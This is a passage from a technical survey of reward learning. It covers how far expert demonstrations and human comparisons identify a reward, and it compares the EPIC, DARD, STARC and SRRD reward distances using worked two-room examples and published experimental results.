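| Optimal expert | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes | Almost never |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy-maximising expert | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
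| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Rewards for impossible transitions; shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and rewards for impossible transitions; more in some environments | Not always | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole paths | At least positive scaling, rewards for impossible transitions, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state; full list unresolved | Not always | Not always |

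An expert that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one. An optimal expert never leaves room 1, whether leaving earns 0 or −5. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 leaves room 1 at 27% of its opportunities if leaving is worse than staying by 1, and at 0.25% if it is worse by 6. The frequency of each mistake therefore shows how much reward is lost by making it, and these losses determine how the reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate prove that an optimal expert's behaviour always determines this ranking only in an environment with one state and two actions. In every other environment, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

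The first row of the table also assumes that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action the expert never takes is not optimal. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would again fit any behaviour.

Engineers usually see an expert's paths, not its whole policy. This makes no difference for the two noisy experts, which try every action and so visit every reachable state. It does matter for an optimal expert that starts in room 1 and stays there forever, because its paths never show what it would do in room 0. Those paths fit R, but they also fit a reward that gives 1.1 for each step spent staying in room 0. Under that reward, an agent in room 0 should stay, which is worth 11, rather than move, which is worth 10. The expert should still stay in room 1, which is worth 10, because leaving is worth only 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The demonstrations do limit the reward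 for staying in room 0, because a large enough reward there would have made the expert leave room 1.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) combines these results with the theorem on the order of policies. An algorithm that correctly models its expert as Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising is guaranteed to learn a reward that ranks policies in the right order. The guarantee covers only the environment that supplied the data, and may fail if the dynamics or discount factor change.

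Real experts don't follow either model exactly. Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong β and still learn the right order, because the error only scales the reward. Any other departure from the model can make the learned order wrong. Suppose leaving room 1 earns −5, and an expert makes the wrong choice 10% of the time in both rooms, however much reward the mistake loses. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 infers a shortfall of log 9, or about 2.2, for both mistakes. The reward it learns ranks alternating above never moving, which reverses the true order.

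However, the learned reward still has the right best policy. An algorithm that uses the Boltzmann-rational model learns a reward with the right best policies from any expert that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An algorithm that assumes an optimal expert has no such guarantee if the expert departs from that assumption at all.

An engineer can also combine data sources. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone if neither divides rewards into classes at least as fine as the other's. For example, action values distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, but not those that differ only by S'-redistribution. The exact returns of whole paths distinguish rewards that differ by S'-redistribution between possible outcomes, but not all those that differ by shaping. In a fixed environment, most common sources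 leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues expect more from combining data from several environments, as Cao and colleagues had done.

### Why mistakes in comparisons can help

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that earns 6 and a gamble that earns 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the safe action is better. If the safe action earned only 1, the gamble would be better. A person who never makes mistakes would rank 10 above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above 0 in both cases, so even unlimited noiseless comparisons of outcomes can't determine the best policy.

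If people make mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, they choose the safe outcome over 0 in 99.75% of comparisons when it earns 6, and in 73% when it earns 1. An engineer can work backwards from the frequencies. If people prefer one path to another with probability p, the gap between the returns is

(1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.73 and β = 1, this gives 1. These mistakes show how much larger one return is than the other, in addition to which is larger, which is all that can be learned from noiseless comparisons.

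Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the most because the theorem allows fragments of any length, including an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment gives the reward for that step directly. Comparing only fragments of equal length reveals less, because adding a constant to the reward for every step would not change the data. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of such limits on length to future work.

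Noiseless comparisons can reveal the relative sizes of rewards in some environments. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a world with one state and two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ. With γ = 0.9, taking the first action twice earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second action once. A person who makes no mistakes will report a tie, which means the second reward must be 1.9 times the first. By contrast, in a world where the agent earns a reward for a single step and nothing afterwards, any positive reward for that step produces the same comparisons.

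Another option is to ask people to choose between lotteries over paths. In the example of the gamble, a choice between the safe outcome and an even chance of 10 or 0 would show which one a person prefers, even if they never made mistakes. By an old result from utility theory, such choices determine returns up to a positive scale and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues show that they therefore determine the reward up to positive scaling, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards for impossible transitions, which is enough to determine the order of policies.

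The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on how people make mistakes. If people chose the worse path 10% of the time however large the gap in value, we could learn only which path was better from the frequencies, as with noiseless comparisons. Mistakes can also have causes unrelated to value. If people choose wrongly 27% of the time because two paths are hard to tell apart on a screen, the formula gives a gap of 1, whatever the true gap is.

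The theorem also assumes that people compare each pair often enough to give exact probabilities. With β = 1 and a gap of 9, they choose the worse path about once in 8,100 comparisons. A thousand comparisons of that pair would most likely contain no mistakes, in which case the data would look the same as if the gap were 20.

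## 2022 to 2025: distances that take the environment into account

EPIC ignores the dynamics, so impossible steps may count as much as possible ones. In the two-room world, four of the eight combinations of room, action and next room are impossible, such as choosing *stay* in room 0 and ending up in room 1.

Suppose one reward gives 1 for every step that ends in room 1 and −1 for every step that ends in room 0, whether or not the step is possible. A second reward matches it on the four possible steps and has the opposite sign on the four impossible ones. Every policy has the same return under both. The average reward for leaving either room is zero under both, so EPIC's canonicalization leaves them unchanged. With uniform coverage of all eight steps, the agreement on four cancels the disagreement on the other four. The correlation is therefore 0 and the EPIC distance is 0.71, the value for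 unrelated rewards.

The reverse error, a small distance between rewards that disagree, is more dangerous. Suppose that on the possible steps, one reward gives 1 for ending in room 1 and −1 for ending in room 0, and the other gives the opposite. On the impossible steps, both give 10 for ending in room 1 and −10 for ending in room 0. The correlation is (400 − 4)/(400 + 4) = 0.98, so the EPIC distance is only 0.10, even though the best policy under either reward is the worst under the other.

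Leaving impossible steps out of the coverage distribution corrects both of these distances, to 0 and 1. But this doesn't work in general, because the canonical form still averages over impossible steps. Let Jackpot equal R, except that choosing *stay* in room 0 and ending up in room 1 gives 101 instead of 1. No policy can collect the 101, but it raises the average reward for steps that start in room 0 from 0.5 to 25.5, and the canonical form carries this error into the rewards for possible steps. The EPIC distance between R and Jackpot is 0.91 even if the comparison covers only the four possible steps.

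Few people would write such a reward by hand, but training can easily produce one because the training data include no impossible steps.

### DARD: averaging over steps that can happen

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Nothing similar occurs in the training data, so the reward model's output for that step is likely to be arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to choose the steps for its averages. It transforms each reward into

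R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S'')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S', A, S'')],

where A is a random action, S' is a state that can follow s, and S'' is a state that can follow s'. The DARD distance is the Pearson distance between the transformed rewards, measured on steps from the environment.

Shaping cancels out, as it does in EPIC. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term. The next two terms cancel this but leave γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S'), which the last term cancels. This holds for any model of the environment, even an inaccurate one.

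Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal among moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They compared several rewards with the true one and trained five policies on each. The table gives the distances, computed on steps taken by a policy that acts at random, and the average true return of the trained policies.

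| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward values on randomly paired states | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
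| Learned from reward values on real steps | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

EPIC gave a small distance when the training data contained randomly paired states, like the steps in EPIC's averages. With data only from the environment, as in practice, it gave a distance of 0.690 in Bouncing Balls to a reward that trained good policies. In Reacher, EPIC also put the reward learned from comparisons closer to the true reward than the one learned from values on real steps, although policies trained on the comparison-based reward did far worse.

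DARD put those two rewards in the right order, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 barely reflect the drop in return from 82.3 to 32.8. The returns in Bouncing Balls were all similar, so that environment is a weak test of whether a distance predicts performance. Stronger evidence comes from Reacher, where Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 random rewards and found that small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Much of this pattern depended on whether the reward favoured or penalised reaching the goal.

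They also found that DARD does badly in the PointMaze environment from the EPIC experiments. Under random coverage, the distance between a learned reward and the true one was 0.195 with DARD and 0.015 with EPIC. Each PointMaze step is so short that all the steps DARD compares have nearly the same reward, so small errors in the reward model dominate the distance. Making each step five times as long lowered the DARD distance to 0.016. They had lengthened the steps in Reacher for the same reason before running the main tests.

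Errors in the model of the environment can also distort DARD's results, unless the two rewards are equivalent on every conceivable step. A driving model trained on data with few crashes may never predict one. If the steps in the comparison contain no crashes either, DARD may give a distance of zero between two rewards that differ only in the values they assign to crashes.

### Objections to DARD

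In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues object that DARD still uses some impossible steps. Its last term pairs S' with S'', which can follow s' but may be unreachable from S'. They prove that DARD can give a positive distance to two rewards that order all policies the same way. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and the two rewards differ only on impossible steps. The example requires a comparison that includes impossible steps, and Wulfe and colleagues avoided such comparisons in their experiments.

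Jackpot shows that the problem remains even when the comparison covers only possible steps. For a step that ends in room 1, the last term in DARD's sampling procedure pairs each action available there, and the room it leads to (*stay* to room 1, *move* to room 0), with both rooms as starting points. One of the four combinations is an impossible step in which *stay* leads from room 0 to room 1, and Jackpot gives it 101. Jackpot's transformed reward is therefore −22 for steps that end in room 1 and −0.5 for steps that end in room 0. For R, the values are 0.5 and −0.5, so the two rewards have a DARD distance of 1, the maximum.

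Skalse and colleagues also say it is unclear whether DARD's transformation preserves the order of policies, because the last term depends on s and s' together and so isn't a form of shaping. In this example the order is not preserved, since never moving becomes the best policy. Wulfe and colleagues knew that the last term was imperfect, but they argue that its steps are at least close to realistic ones and that learned rewards are fairly insensitive to the difference in practice. Jackpot is an extreme case, but they did not prove a regret bound for DARD, so no theorem limits how bad such cases can be.

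### Building a STARC distance

Skalse and colleagues instead started from Skalse and Abate's theorem on when two rewards order policies the same way in a fixed environment. They defined STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between rewards. Each distance removes the effects of shaping and S'-redistribution together, then those of scale, and then measures the difference that remains. The distances vary in how they carry out these steps.

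The canonical form must be linear in the reward and differ from it only by shaping and S'-redistribution. Two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in those ways. One way to meet these conditions is value-adjusted levelling:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' follows the real dynamics and V is the value function, under R, of some fixed policy such as acting at random. The average over S' removes S'-redistribution. Shaping R by Φ lowers V by Φ, so the last two terms undo the shaping. The result doesn't depend on s', so impossible steps have no influence on it.

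In the two-room world, half of a random agent's steps end in room 1, so each room has a value of 5 under R. The canonical value of moving from room 0 to room 1 is 1 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. If R is shaped with potentials of 0 for room 0 and 10 for room 1, the rooms have values of 5 and −5 respectively, and the same move still has a canonical value of 10 − 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.5.

The next stage divides the canonical form by its size. Any norm can measure this size, such as the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the gap between the best and worst expected returns. If a reward gives every policy the same expected return, its canonical form is zero and is left unchanged. The last stage measures the distance between the two results, using a norm or a measure that stays within constant factors of a norm. If both stages use the L2 norm, the distance runs from 0 to 2, twice EPIC's scale,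 and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

The table compares R with other rewards in the two-room world. In each room, the canonical values of the two actions are opposites, so one number per room describes both. The last column gives the worst-case regret as a share of the range of returns under R. This regret is the largest loss under R from any change of policy that does not lower the return under the other reward.

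| Reward compared with R | Canonical value of moving to room 1 | Canonical value of staying in room 1 | STARC distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R with shaping | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Jackpot | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| R with −0.5 for leaving room 1 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| R with −2 for leaving room 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| R with −5 for leaving room 1 | −0.63 | 1.88 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
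| −R | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2 | 1 |

The rewards with −0.5 and −2 are as far from R as they were under EPIC, once the scales match. Neither reward distinguishes impossible steps from possible ones, and random actions in this world lead to each room equally often, so each reward's canonical form is the same as under EPIC.

### Sound, complete and nearly unique

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret. There must be a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

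J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The distance is complete if a large distance guarantees a large worst-case regret. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has a loss of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). The distance between two rewards must also be zero if each gives every policy the same value. Every STARC distance is both sound and complete when states and actions are finite.

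The reason is easiest to see in the space of occupancy measures, where the set of all policies forms a shape with flat faces. In the two-room world, this shape is a triangle whose corners are the occupancy measures of three policies: going to room 1 and staying there, alternating between the rooms, and never moving. Since expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, each reward has one direction across the shape in which its return rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between these directions for R₁ and R₂, and let r be the rate at which R₁'s return rises along its direction.

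Changing the policy means moving from one point of the solid to another. If R₂'s return does not fall, the move makes an angle of at most 90° with R₂'s direction, and so at most 90° + θ with R₁'s. When θ is at most 90°, the loss under R₁ is at most r × W × sin θ, where W is the greatest width of the solid. The range of returns under R₁ is at least r × w, where w is the diameter of a ball that fits inside the solid. Dividing the first bound by the second shows that the loss, as a share of the range, is at most (W/w) sin θ, which proves soundness.

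For completeness, take a move straight across the ball, at right angles to R₂'s direction and as much against R₁'s as possible. R₂'s return stays the same and R₁'s falls by r × w × sin θ, which is at least (w/W) sin θ as a share of the range. Beyond 90°, both arguments work with 1 in place of sin θ. It remains to show that the STARC distance and θ are always within constant factors of each other, which takes up much of the published proof of completeness. (The published proof of soundness adds up differences in reward, like the proof of EPIC's regret bound.)

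EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. In the example with opposite rewards on possible steps and ±10 on impossible ones, replacing 10 with 100 lowers the distance from 0.10 to 0.01, while the worst-case regret stays at 100% of the range. EPIC's regret bound still holds, but only because it is proportional to the overall size of the reward, which grows as fast as the distance shrinks. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be judged against the returns an agent could get, which rewards on impossible steps do not affect.

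A pair of rewards shows that EPIC is not complete. Both are zero unless the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. For that action, the first reward gives 1 if the agent stays in the state and a small positive amount if it moves to a particular other state, and the second reward swaps these values. Both rewards rank policies in the same order under any dynamics, but the EPIC distance between them is above zero.

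Any two distances d₁ and d₂ that are each sound and complete are within constant factors of each other. The worst-case regret, as a share of the range, is at least L₁d₁ and at most U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most (U₂/L₁)d₂. The same argument bounds d₂ by a constant multiple of d₁. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. Their conclusion holds for the form of the guarantee, but the constants depend on the environment and can be large. Two STARC distances may still disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the true reward.

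The guarantee may also be stricter than a user needs. The reward with −5 for leaving room 1 has the same best policy as R, but its distance from R is 1.05. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) includes a distance that is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies under given dynamics.

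Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer a reward from someone who is still learning to act well. They cite EPIC and STARC as measures of error but prove their theorems with simpler ones. If all we know about the learner is that its average regret shrinks to zero, we can predict its best action, but no method is guaranteed to find the values of the other actions.

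### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. In each environment they generated 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from one reward of each pair towards the other in 16 steps, so that some of the rewards they compared were similar. This gave 49,152 pairs to compare in total. For each pair they calculated the regret of using one reward's best policy under the other, averaged over both directions.

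With the L2 norm throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with value-adjusted levelling. It was 0.618 with no canonical form. STARC's correlation rose to 0.873 with the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, but fell as low as 0.707 with other norms. STARC distances are therefore not equally useful, even though they are within constant factors of each other.

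Much of STARC's advantage seems to come from ignoring impossible steps. When Skalse and colleagues weighted each step by its probability, the correlation rose to 0.823 for EPIC and 0.831 for DARD. Impossible steps mattered a great deal in this set-up because each action could lead to only about 5 of the 32 states, while the random rewards covered steps to all 32. Every policy also ran in the environment used to compute the distances, so the test did not measure how well EPIC works when the environment changes, which is its main purpose.

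In environments too large to list, a program has to estimate a STARC distance. It can train a neural network to approximate V for a fixed policy, then sample steps to estimate the norms. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher with four rewards:

| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 |
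| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues think the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise in either direction increases the total. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards, but it is a serious problem for judging a single reward. An engineer who got 0.90 could not tell whether the learned reward was equivalent to the true one. The regret bounds also apply to the exact distance, not to the estimate.

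### A distance for sparse samples

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that STARC's value functions require an iterative calculation that can take about as much computation as finding a policy, when reward distances were meant to avoid that much computation. The objection is only partly fair, because evaluating one fixed policy involves no search for a good one and so can't fail in the way that policy training can. Errors in the estimated values do still affect the distance.

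Their own concern is data that contain only a small part of the conceivable steps. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 squares, so each action has 10,000 combinations of square and next square. An agent with four actions that can only move to neighbouring squares will see fewer than 400 different steps. If the rewards for the rest are unknown, EPIC's averages are missing most of their terms.

Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the effect with eight states and a constant reward of 1, shaped by random potentials of up to 20. When every step was available, EPIC gave the same canonical value regardless of the potentials. The value's standard deviation was 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

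Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses more averages, all built around the sampled steps. Its canonical form starts with

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)],

where S₁ follows s' and S₂ follows s. S₃ covers all the starting states in the sample, and S₄ covers the states that follow them. This removes the potentials of s and s' but leaves the average potentials of the four groups. Four more terms cancel those:

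E[γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)],

where S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. The last two terms may call for steps that are not in the sample. But S₄ includes all of S₁ and S₃ includes all of S₂, so some of the steps they need are likely to be there.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the shaping that remains when steps are missing. Relative to the size of the reward, SRRD's limit is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. The proof assumes that the dynamics would produce almost none of the missing steps. Part of SRRD's advantage comes from the measure, which divides the remaining shaping by the number of terms in the canonical form (eight for SRRD and four for the others).

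They then compared samples from a reward and a shaped version of it in a 20-by-20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls. The true distance between the two rewards is zero, and SRRD approached zero faster than DARD or EPIC as the samples grew. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, coverage stayed below 10%, and EPIC did almost as badly as a comparison with no canonical form.

Another experiment tested how well each distance could identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards with known agents. It covered four kinds of reward in seven domains, including a strategy game and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. For handwritten rewards in the game StarCraft II, for example, its accuracy was 76.5%, against 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. These results show that SRRD is good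 at recognising rewards from the same source, but not how well it predicts regret, which is a different task. The experiments did not include STARC.

### Should a distance depend on the dynamics?

The argument for EPIC's approach is that a reward may still be used after the environment in which it was checked has changed. Suppose the floor of room 0 becomes slippery, so that an agent choosing *stay* there slides into room 1 on 10% of its attempts. Jackpot now gives 101 for each slide. The best policy under Jackpot is to keep choosing *stay* in room 0 and to return there after every slide. Under R, this policy is worth 0.92, while the best policy is worth 10. Before the change, the STARC distance between R and Jackpot was 0, while the EPIC distance, with uniform coverage of all eight combinations, was already 0.68.

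Wulfe and colleagues accept that treating two rewards as different when they disagree only on impossible steps can be justified without further knowledge of the dynamics. They recommend DARD for physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change much. Skalse and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to use a reward in a new environment can compute the distance with the new dynamics. On the slippery floor, the STARC distance between R and Jackpot becomes 1.91, close to the maximum. The user doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because sampling steps from the new environment is enough. Skalse and colleagues therefore don't consider STARC's dependence on the dynamics a meaningful limitation.

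This reply works when the user knows the new environment and can sample from it before relying on the reward. It doesn't help someone who publishes a reward for others to use, or who can't foresee how the environment will change. Skalse and colleagues also describe distances that don't depend on the dynamics, but the guarantees for these are weaker, as they are for EPIC.

EPIC's distance for Jackpot is informative only because the 101 is really part of the reward. A learned reward also assigns a value to every impossible step, and most of these values are accidents of training. EPIC counts them all, including those for steps that no change of environment will make possible, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A large EPIC distance may therefore mean that the reward will fail after a plausible change of environment, or only that it has wrong values for steps that will never happen.

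## 2022 to 2026: rewards that agree in training and part in use

Jackpot misled the agent on the slippery floor because a previously impossible step had become possible. A learned reward can also fail when every step was already possible and the environment changes only slightly.

Suppose the door between the two rooms sticks, so that an attempt to move from room 0 to room 1 succeeds half the time. An expert's reward, R, gives 1 for each step that ends in room 1. An engineer who fits a reward to the expert's behaviour could equally well learn R or Tails, which adds 1,000 to R for each failed attempt and subtracts 1,000 for each successful one. These changes average 0, so they are an S'-redistribution, and no amount of data on the expert's behaviour can reveal them.

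The door then loosens slightly, so attempts succeed 51% of the time. Under Tails, each attempt now adds an expected reward of 0.49 × 1,000 − 0.51 × 1,000 = −20, a loss that the rewards in room 1 can never offset. An agent trained on Tails therefore stays in room 0 and gets a true return of 0, while the best policy gets 9.12. Heads, which swaps the two signs, adds 20 per attempt. Heads and Tails were equivalent when the door was fair, but their STARC distance is now 0.997 on a scale with a maximum of 1, half the maximum of the scale used so far.

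Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the dynamics has this effect, even if it slightly alters the outcome of just one action in one state. Whatever the expert does, the rewards that fit its behaviour include pairs whose distance under the new dynamics is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. If one of them is the true reward, the engineer may learn the other. The theorem covers all three standard models of the expert (optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising), because S'-redistribution doesn't affect the behaviour of any of them.

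The same thing happens when the discount factor changes. In the example where the door always works, shaping R with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 1,000 under γ = 0.90 adds 900 for entering room 1, −100 for each step spent staying there and −1,000 for leaving. Under γ = 0.91, the first two amounts would have to be 10 higher for the shaping to be harmless. An agent with the new discount factor therefore loses 10 for every step that ends in room 1, where R gives it only 1. The learned reward is now equivalent to −9R, at the maximum distance from R, and its best policy never enters room 1. If Φ(1) had been 100, the shaping would have cancelled R exactly, and any larger value would have reversed it.

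Shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps, and the discount factor determines how much reward at one step offsets a change at another. If the discount factor changes, these changes no longer cancel, which leaves an error proportional to the amount of reward moved. The expert's behaviour doesn't limit that amount. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor allows the maximum distance between rewards, as long as the agent's choice of action affects the next state in at least one state.

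These theorems concern what the data can rule out, and an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would choose R over Tails. Skalse and Abate accept that this preference helps if the true reward is probably simple too. But a misleading reward needs to be large only when the change is small. In their grid example, an agent that tries to go right may slip diagonally, so it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The other directions work similarly. One reward could give 1 for each of those three moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. Both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, but if the agent stops slipping, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

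### What a reward needs in order to transfer

Tails depends on whether an attempt succeeds, so an engineer could exclude it by allowing the reward to depend only on the state and the action. No two such rewards differ by S'-redistribution alone, but they can still differ by a combination of shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate warn that the restriction changes little overall.

For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for each step that starts in room 1, and the door to that room works half the time. Shaping with Φ(1) = 1,000 adds an average of 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 450 to each attempt to enter room 1. The engineer can add this 450 directly to the reward for attempting, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the door later works 51% of the time, the harmless amount would be 459. The agent now receives 9 too little for each attempt, so it stays in room 0 and gives up a true return of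 8.21.

Allowing the reward to depend only on the state is more effective. Shaping then has to give both actions in a room the same average bonus, or the result would depend on the action. In the two rooms, this forces the potentials to be equal, so the only change still possible is adding a constant to every reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite their earlier proof that the reward must be known up to a constant for exact transfer to every set of dynamics, or even to all those close to a given one. The restriction is safe only if the true reward does not depend on actions, a condition that fails for a robot that has to save energy.

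The other reply is to collect data from several environments. If two experts want the same thing under different dynamics, a shaping bonus has to be invisible in both environments to escape notice. For rewards that depend on the state and action, work from 2021 and 2022 reduced this to a condition on a matrix:

rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Here |S| is the number of states. Each half of the matrix turns a potential into the shaping reward it produces (with the sign reversed) in one of the environments. A constant potential produces the same reward in both, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. If the rank equals 2|S| − 1, the two environments share only constant shaping rewards, and the experts together determine the reward up to a constant.

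This result assumes that the engineer knows both experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what can happen with a merely good estimate. In their example, the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment the agent's actions have no effect, and in the second they have a very slight effect in one state. The rank condition holds. But the negative of the true reward explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly, since neither expert has much to decide. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to remain in state 1, an agent with the learned reward prefers to leave. (The true reward here depends only on the state, so that restriction also fails if actions have no effect in training.)

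They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping rewards of each environment form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, like a line or a plane. Two such subspaces always share the constants, so the first angle between them is zero, and the second, θ₂, measures how different the environments are. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, its regret under any dynamics whatever is at most

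ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the problem. An angle of 6° makes the bound about 91 times as large as an angle of 60°.

The theorem assumes that the experts visit every state and seek reward plus a bonus, such as entropy, that makes them try every action. Its constants are also enormous. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, one factor alone is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that ε̂ would have to be very small, and note that the bound describes the worst case. Their experiment was more encouraging. They learned rewards from two experts in a grid. On the simplest reading of the set-up, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. They then tested the rewards under a south wind, and in still air with the actions relabelled. The rewards transferred better when stronger wind made the experts'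 environments more different, as the theorem predicts.

They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to nearby dynamics. This is compatible with the theorem that any change in dynamics, however slight, allows the maximum distance, because their bound grows with D², where D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the engineer is willing to consider. If the engineer rules out bonuses in the thousands, a slight change in dynamics can do only slight damage.

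### When the model of the expert is wrong

So far we have assumed that the engineer knows how the expert's behaviour depends on its reward. Real people don't follow any of the standard models of behaviour, and a wrong model can distort the learned reward even if the environment never changes. For the earlier expert, who loses 5 points for leaving room 1 but makes mistakes equally often in both rooms, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality learns a reward equivalent to R, at a STARC distance of 0.52 from the true reward.

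*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* identifies which departures from the assumed model of the expert are tolerable. An algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising expert learns a reward within ε of the true one exactly when the expert behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. In the later version by Skalse and Abate, this allows the reward's canonical form to change by at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times its size, or about 20% for ε = 0.1, in addition to any changes that preserve the order of policies.

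In every model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, a small error in the predicted behaviour can cause a large error in the reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 chooses room 1 on 50.25% of its steps under the reward 0.01R and on 49.75% under −0.01R. These two rewards are at the maximum distance from each other, but an engineer would need roughly 150,000 observed choices to estimate the frequency to within a quarter of a percentage point.

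People with almost no preferences are perhaps not a serious concern, but Skalse and Abate prove that an engineer can't exclude them by requiring every reward to have a certain size. The same large shaping bonus can bring both 0.01R and −0.01R up to that size without affecting behaviour. Requiring a minimum size for the canonical form would exclude this example, but the engineer would then be assuming that the expert cares at least that much about what happens.

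Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are more worrying because they are easy to make. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* notes that published estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably. If the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the expert uses 0.91, the learned reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one. This is because two rewards can produce the same behaviour under 0.91 but be at distance 1 under 0.90. The algorithm gets the same data from both and returns the same answer, which by the triangle inequality must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Measuring the distance under 0.91 doesn't help, because then rewards that the algorithm treats as equivalent can be far apart. A wrong model of the dynamics has the same consequence. As with transfer, the proofs rely on large hidden bonuses, so they show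 that no guarantee exists, but not how often a real algorithm would go this far wrong.

### Proxies that can never mislead

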